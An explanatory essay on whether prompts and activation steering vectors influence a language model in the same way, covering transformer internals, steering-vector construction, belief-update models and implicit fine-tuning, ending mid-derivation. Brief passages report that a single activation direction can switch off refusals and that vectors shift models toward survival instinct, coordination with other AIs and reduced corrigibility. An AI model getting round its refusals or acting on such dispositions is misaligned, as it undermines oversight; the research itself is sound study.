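# Prompts and Activation Steering: Are They the Same Kind of Influence on a Language Model?

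## How prompts and steering vectors reach a model's activations

A large language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. People can change the model's behavior by retraining it, which changes its weights, the numbers stored in it during training. They can also write something into its input, which is prompting, or leave the weights and input alone and change its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether they modify weights, inputs or activations, and calls the last group steering.

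A person who prompts a model writes text, while a person who steers it adds a list of numbers to the model's activations as it runs. Although the two methods look very different, some researchers treat them as ways to get the same result. If they are right, the distinction between persuading someone and tampering with them may not apply to language models. Judging whether they are right requires some knowledge of how a model gets from its input to the next word.

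### One token through a transformer

Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a list of numbers (512 in the original 2017 transformer) stored as a row in a table called the embedding matrix. In the simplest scheme, the model adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text, and starts its computation from the sum.

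From there the token passes through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer does two computations, attention and a feedforward step, and adds both results to the token's running list of numbers. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is an activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the whole scheme in one line. If h is the activation and ℓ the number of the layer, then

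h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output + feedforward output.

So a layer never replaces the stream. It only adds to it, and adding is also all that a steering vector does.

Attention lets tokens influence each other. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired," the model needs information about the chicken in the stream of the token "it" to continue the text sensibly. Three sets of trained weights turn each token's activation into three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. To score how well the query of "it" matches the key of each token up to that point, the model multiplies the two lists number by number, sums the products, and divides by a constant that keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one (scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12).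 The model averages the values using these weights, restores the result to the original length with one more multiplication, and adds it to the stream of "it". If the key of "chicken" matches well, most of the information added comes from "chicken".

A layer runs attention several times in parallel, and each copy, called a head, has its own weights. A mask keeps each token from using information from later tokens, so information flows only forward through the text.

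The feedforward step is a small two-stage network that transforms each token's activation separately, with the same weights at every position. Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only component in a layer that takes in information from other tokens' streams.

After the top layer, the model multiplies the last token's activation by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

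### Where a prompt enters

A prompt is text that someone gives a model to get it to do something. Chat products usually put a system prompt, a hidden instruction that sets the model's role and tone, before the user's message. Suppose the system prompt is "Answer cheerfully" and the user asks about the weather. The two words of the instruction become tokens, which pass through the layers like any others and have keys and values at each layer. As the model processes the question and then each word of its own answer, the queries of those later tokens can match the instruction's keys, which adds information from the instruction's values to the later tokens' residual streams. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) stresses that the answer's activations have access to the instruction only through attention.

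The amount of information that attention carries from a prompt token to a later token depends on how well the later token's query matches the prompt token's key, so it varies across tokens and layers and is not set by hand.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from instructions or examples in its input. Unlike training, it leaves the weights unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of their textbook, describe a prompt as a learning signal that changes only the context and the activations. The model loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Some authors use "in-context learning" only for prompts that contain worked examples of a task, but the wider sense, which includes plain instructions and dialogue, is the one that matters for a comparison with steering.

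Heyman and Vandeputte also give a way to write down what a prompt does. The model generates an answer with the instruction in place, then processes the same answer with the instruction removed. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives the prompt's contribution at every token and layer. This method can describe any prompt as a set of additions to the activations the model would otherwise have had. The description neither assumes nor explains how the prompt works, but it is useful because it puts prompts in the same units as steering vectors.

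### Where a steering vector enters

Activation steering skips the text. The experimenter picks a layer, one or more token positions, a direction v and a number α called the steering coefficient, and while the model runs replaces the activation h at those places with

h + αv.

The coefficient scales the steering vector, and a negative coefficient reverses its direction. The remaining layers then process the altered activation as usual. Steering this way requires access to the running model's internals, which ordinary users of a chat product don't have.

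In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the researchers add the vector at layer 40 at every token position. They chose that layer partly because half the network comes after it and can act on the change. They always used the most probable token, so that differences between runs could not be due to chance, and included a run with α set to zero as a control.

Adding a steering vector at one token also affects later tokens. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes steering as a recursive process, in which each new activation depends on earlier activations that already contain the vector, and then has the vector added to it as well. Attention again carries the effect from earlier tokens to later ones. Once steering changes a word of the answer, that word also becomes part of the input for everything after it. The model is soon working from text it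 would not otherwise have produced, so the effects of the vector are harder to separate from the effects of the words in practice than the formula suggests.

The vector itself has to come from somewhere. Researchers can train one, or take it from a classifier that detects some trait in the activations, but a very common recipe is the difference in means. Collect prompts that show the trait and prompts that show its opposite or lack it. Record the activation for each at a fixed layer, usually at the last token. Average each group and subtract:

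v = (mean activation, prompts with the trait) − (mean activation, prompts without it).

Ostermann and colleagues trace the idea from Activation Addition to Contrastive Activation Addition. Activation Addition, from 2023, took the difference between a model's activations on just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition averaged over many pairs, which gave a more robust vector. Both methods compute the vector from text prompts. The difference in means summarizes how a batch of prompts affected the model as a single direction, which is one reason people suspect that steering and prompting are fundamentally the same.

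### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries where these have two. Say that two cheerful prompts give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and that two gloomy ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The cheerful mean is (4, 1) and the gloomy mean is (1, 2). Subtracting gives the steering vector

v = (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1).

If a neutral sentence has the activation (2, 2), adding the vector with a coefficient of 0.5 gives (2, 2) + (1.5, −0.5) = (3.5, 1.5).

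To see how this affects the output, suppose the layer is the last one and the vocabulary has only two words, "lovely" and "dreadful", whose scores are the first and second numbers. Before steering, the scores are equal, so each word has a probability of one half. After steering, they are 3.5 and 1.5, and softmax gives "lovely" a probability of about 88%. A coefficient of −0.5 would have produced (0.5, 2.5) and given "dreadful" that probability instead.

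In this example, the −1 in the vector comes entirely from the gloomy prompt at (1, 3). If that prompt had been at (1, 1) like the other gloomy one, the vector would have been (3, 0). The difference in means captures whatever separates the two sets of prompts, and gloom may be only part of that. The size of the shift depends on the vector's length as well as the coefficient. The vector (3, −1) is about 3.16 units long. *From Behavior to Mechanism* scales its steering vectors to length one, and doing the same here would take a coefficient of about 1.58 to produce the same shift as 0.5 does with the unscaled vector. The formula also doesn't keep the result within the range of ordinary prompts. With a coefficient of 2, the neutral sentence moves to (8, 0), well beyond either cheerful example.

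Suppose instead that someone had typed "It is a wonderful morning" before the neutral sentence, and that attention had moved its activation from (2, 2) to exactly (3.5, 1.5). The probabilities would be the same 88% and 12%. Anything the model computes from that activation alone is the same whichever method produced it. Real models never match this example fully, because a prompt also leaves its own tokens for later ones to attend to, and because an exact match between activations may be impossible. But the example still shows why the comparison is philosophically awkward.

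### An argument and a brain stimulator

With people, these two kinds of influence seem easy to tell apart. Suppose a woman is deciding how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and a friend argues that the stranger needs it more. The woman can ask whether that is true, consider her own rent, and say no. The friend has influenced her by engaging her reasons, that is, by offering a consideration she can understand, weigh and reject.

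*Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a money-sharing game while a weak alternating current, applied through the scalp, synchronized the rhythms of two distant brain regions. The players became more generous. The current gave them nothing to check or reject. It bypassed their reasons, in the sense that it influenced them without going through their weighing of considerations.

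*The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* describes a closely related distinction drawn by the legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel. Indirect interventions enter through the senses and are processed by the mind, while direct ones reach the brain in some other way. Those who think this difference matters morally usually argue that people have most control over influences they consciously perceive, because they can think about them.

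That distinction concerns the route an influence takes, which is an imperfect guide to whether it offers reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's mind with reasons and might now try charm, exaggeration or guilt. He would still be influencing her through speech, as he was when he gave her reasons.

The analogy of the prompt as the argument and the steering vector as the current only partly fits language models. Mishra and colleagues come close to it when they compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation instead of through the person's own motor control. But many prompts work without offering anything like a reason. Jurafsky and Martin report that worked examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's performance, apparently because the examples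 mainly show the task and the format. Steering also bypasses only part of the model. A vector added at layer 40 skips the embedding and the lower layers, but all the layers above process it together with everything else in the stream. If a model does anything that can be called weighing, and does it in those upper layers, then the vector goes through that weighing too.

Prompts and steering vectors both affect a model by changing its activations, and activations are all the model has to work with between its input and its output. It is therefore unclear what it could mean to engage a model's reasons rather than bypass them.

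### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of prompts and steering vectors tend to conflate three claims: that both change a model's activations, that they change them in the same way, and that they should be judged the same way morally. Support for one claim is then easily mistaken for support for another.

Prompts and steering vectors both change activations, but this is trivially true. The next-token probabilities are a fixed function of the final activation, so if the weights stay constant, anything that changes the probabilities must change activations. This is as true of a typo or a page of random characters as it is of a careful argument. Similarly, the friend's plea and the electric current both changed the state of the decider's brain, but that doesn't show that pleading with someone and applying a current to their brain are the same kind of act.

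A prompt changes a model's activations through attention, while a steering vector is added to them. Whether the resulting changes are the same is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what counts as the same. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that both methods shift the model's belief in the same hidden concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the changes token by token and found that prompts strongly affect some tokens and barely affect others, whereas the usual steering methods act with equal strength wherever they are applied. Mishra and colleagues prove, under assumptions they regard as realistic, that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering does. These findings are compatible, because two methods could change behaviour according to the same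 law while changing activations differently.

Whether prompts can change activations in the same ways as steering vectors matters for safety as well as ethics. Researchers have shown that adding or removing a single direction in a model's activations can switch its refusals on or off, and some take this as a sign that safety training is fragile. These results don't show whether someone who can only write prompts could exploit the same weakness. Anyone who assumes so is assuming that prompts can do to activations what vectors do.

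The claim that prompts and steering vectors deserve the same verdict is a moral one, and measuring activations can't settle it. Inferring it from a similarity of mechanism requires a parity argument, which assumes that influences that work alike should be judged alike. That assumption is open to doubt. A sedative works the same way whether a patient asks for it or a stranger slips it into her drink, but the two acts are morally very different. A difference in mechanism wouldn't be enough to justify different verdicts either, since the difference might not matter morally. On one view, the line between engaging and bypassing depends on reasons rather than mechanism. If so, we would need to establish whether a language model can weigh considerations at all, and whether a given prompt or vector uses that capacity.

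## The view that both change the same internal beliefs

Researchers often compute steering vectors from prompts, and the case for treating the two as one kind of influence starts there. If such a vector stores part of the prompts' effect, adding it later might amount to prompting the model without the words. Bigelow and colleagues go further, arguing that both methods change a single quantity, the model's belief in a concept. They also give an equation for the effect of using both at once.

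### Vectors made from prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, tested Activation Addition with a vector made from "Love" and "Hate". Given "I hate you because", the unaltered model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and the model with the vector added continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A similar vector for weddings raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90% in GPT-2-XL, a tiny model by current standards.

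*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used the averaged version of the method, with hundreds of pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, followed by the letter of an answer. In one prompt the letter stood for the answer that showed some behavior, such as flattering the user, and in the other it stood for the opposite answer. The researchers recorded the activations at the two letters and subtracted one from the other. The question cancels out because both prompts contain it. The effect of the letters themselves cancels only when the differences are averaged across pairs, and only if "A" is the flattering answer about as often as "B".

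Persona vectors, the subject of a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, are directions for character traits. *Persona Matters* (2026) builds them from opposed system prompts, one encouraging a trait and the other its opposite. The model answers the same 20 questions under each prompt, and the vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers. *PERSONA* (2026) has a language model write the opposed prompts from a description of the trait, and even small open models wrote prompts that gave good vectors. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) later extended the method to single words, which have no natural opposite. For "bank" and "treasury", a language model writes two lists of clues that evoke the words without naming them. Both lists include "money" and "finance", but "teller" appears only in the list for "bank" and "bonds" only in the list for "treasury".

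A vector derived from a prompt doesn't necessarily have the same effect as the prompt. To show that it does, researchers have to remove the prompt, add the vector instead and see whether the effect remains.

### Moving the effect of examples to another input

Two papers from October 2023 did this with worked examples. In Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, a typical prompt reads "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and the model should answer "Yellow". The researchers gave a model the examples followed by an irrelevant item, "Plum", and copied the last arrow's activation at an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on a new item and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's activation with the copy. Over 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, this preserved 80–90% of the accuracy the models had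 with real examples. With neither the examples nor the copy, accuracy was 10–20%.

The copied activation, called a task vector, could override examples still in the prompt. When the examples showed verbs changed to the past tense but the vector came from a prompt that showed them changed to "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, the model performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

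Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that carry this information. They found a small set of attention heads, ten in GPT-J, whose outputs contributed most to the right answer. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task and summed the averages to get a function vector, which they added to the last token of inputs without examples. GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the much larger Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that the model got right with ten real examples, so they show how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduced. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word X, it usually means", with a real word in place of X, GPT-J almost never continued with an antonym, but it did so 68% of the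 time with the antonym vector added.

This is much better evidence for sameness than a vector's origin. The models had compressed a list of examples into something that fits in one activation, and it had most of its effect even without the list. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector forms as a linear combination (weighted sum) of the examples in the prompt. A mean is also a weighted sum, so if the conjecture holds, the model does something close to what an experimenter does when averaging activations.

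These tasks are very simple, though, and Hendel and colleagues tested only one-token answers. Different prompts for the same task can also produce different internal representations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples. The two kinds of vector relied on different but partly overlapping sets of attention heads, and adding an instruction vector to an example vector helped further. A steering vector might therefore resemble one way of prompting for a task much more closely than it resembles another.

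In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured how much of an instruction's effect a single vector could reproduce. They gave models the same texts under two instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" Then they looked for a rule that would turn each text's activation under the first instruction into its activation under the second. The simplest rule adds the same vector for every text, as ordinary steering does. Across six models, three of which also process images, that rule accounted for the largest share of the change, especially in the early layers.

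However, a fixed vector shifts all the texts by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change. It can't group the sad stories apart from the joyful ones, as asking about emotion did. Nearly recovering that arrangement required an affine map, in which every number in the new activation is a weighted sum of all the old numbers plus a constant. Affine maps also brought the models' answers closer to those they gave under the second instruction. So a steering vector can be a decent first approximation to an instruction, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that steering may work partly for that reason. But the vector leaves out the part of the instruction's effect that depends on the text, which is also why Heyman and Vandeputte analyze prompting as steering that varies from token to token.

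### Which text, and which token

Someone who builds a vector from prompts has to choose what the model reads and which token's activation to keep. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied these two choices and kept the method of steering fixed. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets, which included mentioning coffee, sounding angry and filling answers with emojis. For the emoji target the model might read an instruction and a question, the same text followed by an emoji-heavy answer, or the answer alone. They kept either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens, and another language model judged whether steering had worked. Averaged over the models, these were the success rates:

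| What the model read | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

The best text for extracting an emoji vector contains no emojis and stops where the model is about to produce some. Text full of emojis is a poor source. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector mostly captures what the model is about to do rather than what it has just read or written.

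They checked this with tasks such as giving an antonym, which are complete once the answer appears. In these tasks, activations from just before the answer steered far better than averages that included it. They argue that averages over answers do better for styles because a model in the middle of an emoji-heavy answer is usually about to write another emoji. When they removed the "about to" direction from vectors built on prompts with answers, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points. The success rates are for the best layer and strength found in each condition, so they show the best a source can achieve rather than what a user should expect.

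The most effective vectors come from the model's state after it reads an instruction and just before it answers, so they seem to capture the instruction's effect and not merely the style of the resulting text. This arguably supports the view that prompts and steering change the same internal beliefs. But the phrase "the vector for cheerfulness" is imprecise, because two people could start from the same cheerful prompts, use activations from different tokens, and get vectors of very different strength.

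Averaging also loses a good deal of information. An instruction to be cheerful presumably affects a question about the weather differently from a question about a funeral, and the mean over many questions keeps only what the effects share. It also loses the order of the words and the keys and values of the instruction's tokens, which later tokens could have attended to. If the average runs over tokens as well as prompts, it mixes states in which the model is about to act with states in which it has finished. The result needn't be the activation of any prompt. In the invented example, the two cheerful prompts were at (3, 1) and (5, 1), but their mean was (4, 1). A separate objection to the sameness view starts from this mismatch.

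Averaging also keeps unwanted information, such as the chat format and the beginnings of a generic answer. Ye and colleagues removed some of it by subtracting, from each prompt's activation, the activation from a copy that lacked the instruction or examples but ended in the same question and the same first words of an answer. In Gemma, one of the three models, this raised the success rate of averaged vectors to 86%, compared with 60% for an ordinary contrast.

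### One sum for both methods

The activations produced by prompts and by steering match only partially. Bigelow and colleagues propose a theory about beliefs instead. They treat a language model as if it were estimating which of two concepts fits the conversation, such as a nihilistic persona or its usual one. A belief, in their sense, is the probability that the model gives to a concept, and they infer it from the model's answers.

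Their starting point is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the concept applied, divided by how probable it would be otherwise. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

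log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

Log odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, and negative log odds mean a lower probability. Bigelow and colleagues claim that steering changes the first term on the right and that examples in the prompt change the second.

Their argument about steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores concepts as directions in its activations. Suppose that an activation is a sum of such directions, all nearly at right angles to each other, and that the log odds of a concept rise in proportion to the amount of its direction in the sum. Adding m copies of the direction then raises the log odds by a fixed number times m, whatever the input. A cheerfulness vector should therefore raise the log odds of cheerfulness as much on a gloomy text as on a happy one. A change in the prior odds would also shift the log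 odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the evidence.

Examples enter through the likelihood ratio. Every example answered as the nihilist would answer counts against the usual persona. If all examples counted equally, the log odds would rise in a straight line with their number, N. Earlier studies had found that later examples add less than early ones, so the theory replaces N with N raised to a power below one. The full equation is

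log posterior odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here m is the steering coefficient, b is the log prior odds without steering, and a and γ are how much a unit of steering and a unit of evidence, respectively, change the log odds. α sets how quickly the effect of further examples declines, although the symbol often stands for the steering coefficient elsewhere.

### The persona experiments

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation with sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The main experiments covered five personas that models rarely adopt unprompted: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the matching answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only made the model more likely to say "yes" would not increase the overall share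 of matching answers.

Each prompt contained 0 to 128 example questions, answered as the persona would answer them, followed by the test question. The researchers also added a difference-in-means vector at one layer, which was layer 12 in the main model, Llama-3.1-8B. They tested every combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, and for each one averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random selections of examples. They then fitted the equation's four free parameters to the resulting 725 averages for each persona and model.

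They then left out about three neighboring steering strengths at a time, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predicted and measured results was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. It was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and for a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For traits that models display more readily, such as an interest in music, it fell to 0.87. In a task where the model had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial news, it was 0.96.

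The measured curves have the shape the equation implies. As examples accumulate, expression of the persona stays low at first, rises quickly, then levels off. Steering toward the persona shifts the whole curve toward fewer examples, and steering away shifts it toward more. Setting the log odds to zero and solving for N predicts the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more probable of the two. These predictions correlated with the measured crossover points at 0.97 in the main model and 0.91 in Qwen.

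### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why the change looks sudden. Suppose a persona's log odds start at −4, a probability of about 2%. A steering vector that adds 2 raises them to −2, or 12%. Without steering, examples that add 4 raise them to 0, or 50%. Using both raises them to +2, or 88%.

The vector raises the probability by ten percentage points on its own and by 38 when the examples are also present, even though the equation has no interaction term. This happens because the same change in log odds moves a probability near one half much more than one near zero. Adding one unit of log odds raises a 2% probability to 5%, but a 50% probability to 73%. A developer who tested a steered model only in short conversations might therefore conclude that the vector did almost nothing, then find that it greatly changes the model's behavior in a long one.

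The equation also shows how steering changes the number of examples needed. If the effect of N examples is the square root of N, raising the log-odds from −4 to 0 takes 16 examples without steering, 4 with the vector added, and 36 with it subtracted. The sameness view is strongest here, because both methods act on one scale. Someone who saw only a 50% chance of the nihilistic answer couldn't tell whether 16 examples had produced it or 4 examples and the vector.

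Yet although the theory describes both methods with the same equation, only the effect of prompting depends on what the input says. The paper's summary for the ICML 2026 conference describes examples in a prompt as acting like evidence, and a change to the activations as nudging the model's prior tendency. Suppose two jurors both think there is an even chance that the defendant is guilty, one because of what several witnesses said and the other because of a suspicion held before the trial. If the witnesses admit to lying, only the first juror has a reason to reconsider. Similarly, in the theory, examples that contradict the persona would lower the log odds, but the steering term stays at a·m whatever the prompt contains.

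It is less clear whether the words "prior" and "evidence" accurately describe the difference between steering and prompting. The experiments used only examples that agreed with the persona, so they tested different amounts of evidence but no evidence against it. The equation adds the prior and the evidence together, so adding 2 to either has the same effect. Steering looks like a change in the prior because its contribution stays the same as examples accumulate. A one-line instruction to answer like a nihilist might also make a constant contribution. If so, some prompts would count as changes to the prior too, and the distinction between prior and evidence would not match the one between vectors and text.

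Ostermann and colleagues use the same metaphor the other way round. They say prompting changes the starting point and steering deflects the path from there. They are describing the model's computation, which a prompt enters at the start and a steering vector enters partway through, whereas Bigelow and colleagues are describing its beliefs. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the imagery is not evidence for either.

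### What a good fit shows about mechanism

Older data allow a rough check on whether the two effects add. Panickssery and colleagues combined their vectors with system prompts that asked Llama 2 13B for a behavior or its opposite, and reported the average probability of the answer that matched the behavior over 50 questions. For willingness to coordinate with other AIs, the probability was 22% with neither, 39% with the vector alone and 34% with the encouraging prompt alone. If the effects add in log odds, the two together should give 54%, which is what the researchers measured. For survival instinct, the predicted figure is 77% and the measured figure is 78%. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, both figures are 93%.

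The pattern broke when they subtracted the vector instead. The model preferred short-term rewards with a probability of 81% when prompted to do so. Without the prompt, subtracting the vector lowered the probability only from 49% to 44%, so the sum predicts about 78% for the prompt and subtraction together. The measured figure was 48%, only four points higher than with subtraction alone. Averages over 50 questions are a crude test, and these prompts were instructions, not examples, but simple addition evidently fails for some combinations of prompt and vector.

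Even where the effects add, this is weak evidence about what happens inside the model. The log odds of "yes" against "no" are the difference between two scores, each a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation. A vector added at the last layer would therefore shift the log odds by a nearly constant amount in any model, whether or not it had anything worth calling a belief. This cannot fully explain the persona experiments, where the vector was added many layers before the output and the matching answer was "no" half the time. But it means that additivity in log odds is not in itself a sign of belief. The held-out test was also fairly easy, since most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths that the researchers had used in the fit.

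Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation describes averages over many prompts, not individual runs, and holds only for moderate steering. Under the equation, more steering in one direction always increases belief, but with very large coefficients the answers drift back toward 50%, even after many examples. They suggest that such vectors push the activations out of the region where beliefs are linear. In one model, Phi-4-mini, their vectors had no clear effect.

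They also considered only whether a concept was present or absent. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes reading a story as following a path through a space of beliefs, where each point gives a probability for each of six emotions. In such a space, a vector for anger might lower the probability of happiness a lot and that of fear hardly at all, and a single log-odds number can't represent that difference.

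Testing whether a vector recreates what a prompt does requires an experiment on the model's activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran one with function vectors. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. Each saw ten examples with the answers shuffled, which hid the task, and the researchers then used a vector to try to restore it. For comparison, they copied in the last token's activations from a prompt with correct examples, at the chosen layer and every later one. The vector achieved 54% of the gain from this copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

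To do this, however, the vector had to be 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. At that typical length, it achieved less than 2% of the gain. Copying the correct prompt's own activation at that one layer also achieved almost nothing, so the vector can't have worked by restoring the activation that the correct examples would have produced there. In Qwen, another task's vector of the same length worked at least as well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vector conveyed a belief about which task to perform. When the researchers changed which labels stood for which answers, the unsteered models followed the new scheme, but part of the vector's effect remained tied to the old label.

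This seems to conflict with the task vector results of Hendel and colleagues, who also copied a single activation but kept most of the examples' effect. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference. Hendel and colleagues searched for the layer where copying worked best, whereas Shih and colleagues used the layer where their function vector worked best, which was quite low in the network. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and one layer per model, always at the last token, and they note that the model may hold the relevant state elsewhere or spread it over several tokens.

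In another experiment, Shih and colleagues did find a change to activations that behaved like a change of belief. They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the position after each one. Part of the position depended on the order of the moves, so the models had to keep track of it. At one step, the researchers used a difference in means confined to a few directions to make the activation encode a different position, without changing the written text. The main model then worked out its next position from the altered one in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When the researchers swapped the upcoming move for a different one, the result usually changed to match. The model reasoned from the position supplied by the vector as it would have from one it had worked out itself. Each steering vector has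 to be tested separately for this effect, because a curve of yes-or-no answers can look the same whether or not the model reasons this way.

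## The view that reading a prompt is implicit fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a small set of examples, which permanently changes its weights. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, which is a large part of why it looks more like talking to a model than operating on it. Several groups of researchers have argued that this difference is smaller than it seems, because a model that reads a prompt behaves as if its weights had been temporarily changed. Their argument compares prompts with retraining, but it also involves steering vectors, which Bigelow and colleagues compared with prompts by their effect on belief. The argument's central result is an exact theorem, so the dispute is mostly about what the theorem implies.

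### Gradient descent inside attention

Most training uses gradient descent. The training software measures the error in a model's output, calculates how the error would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In late 2022, three papers argued that transformers can do something similar with the examples in a prompt.

A model with a single weight shows the idea. Suppose it predicts y by multiplying x by w, w starts at 0, and the only training example has x = 2 and y = 6. The prediction is 0, which is 6 too low. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent raises w by 0.1 × 6 × 2 = 1.2, so for a new input of 3 the model predicts 3.6. Multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same answer while w stays at 0. The old input times the new one is 6, and 6 times the scaled error, 0.1 × 6 = 0.6,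 is 3.6. This second calculation is attention without the softmax, with the old input as the key, the new input as the query, and the scaled error as the value.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one attention layer without softmax can reproduce a step of gradient descent on linear regression, the task of fitting a weighted sum to data. They first wrote suitable weights by hand. Then they trained such a layer on randomly generated regression problems, and it arrived at equivalent weights by itself. They expected this to explain only "a limited part of a complex process" in larger models.

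Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, also proved that a transformer can carry out gradient descent on such problems, but the predictions of the 16-layer model they trained were much closer to those of ordinary least squares, a formula that finds the best fit directly, than to those of one gradient step. They noted that their measure of agreement compares outputs, regardless of the algorithm that produced them.

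Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to real language models and introduced the phrase "implicit finetuning". They dropped the softmax from the attention formula and showed that the examples in a prompt then have the same effect as adding a matrix to the weights. They also compared prompting two GPT models with fine-tuning them on the same examples, across six classification tasks. Prompting corrected 86% of the wrong answers that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one.

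That overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that the two methods work the same way, because a method that gets nearly everything right will also get right most of what a weaker method does, however either one works. In one test of telling positive sentences from negative ones, the smaller model scored 71% unaided, 74% after fine-tuning and 93% with examples in the prompt. The argument also leaves out the softmax, which real models use.

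### A change of weights that reproduces a prompt

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, leave attention as it is and look for the weight change in the feedforward step that follows it. Let x be the token that the model is working on and C the prompt that comes before it. Attention's output for the token is A(x) without the prompt and A(C, x) with it. The difference is the context vector:

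δA = A(C, x) − A(x).

The feedforward network starts by multiplying attention's output by a weight matrix W, a table of numbers that turns one list into another by taking weighted sums. In the simplest version of the design, everything later in the layer depends only on that product. So a changed matrix, W + ΔW, can stand in for the prompt if it gives the same product without it:

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x).

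Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves the matching equation:

ΔW A(x) = W δA.

This equation settles what ΔW must do to one list of numbers, A(x), but not what it does to any other list, so many matrices satisfy it. Dherin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. That matrix has no effect on any list at right angles to A(x), since such an effect would make the matrix larger without helping to solve the equation. The formula for it is

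ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in A(x). A column times a row makes a table in which each entry is one number from the column times one from the row. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) confirms the formula, because the row times A(x) gives ‖A(x)‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves W δA, as the matching equation requires. The formula works unless A(x) is all zeros. The update has rank one, meaning its output always lies along a single direction, here that of W δA.

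The derivation makes no assumptions about the prompt or how attention works, so it doesn't require a simplified version of attention.

### The same update on another query

Suppose W is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves any input unchanged. Let A(x) be (1, 0) and A(C, x) be (1, 1). The context vector is then (0, 1), W δA is also (0, 1), and ‖A(x)‖² is 1. The column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0) gives an update with rows

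(0, 0)
(1, 0).

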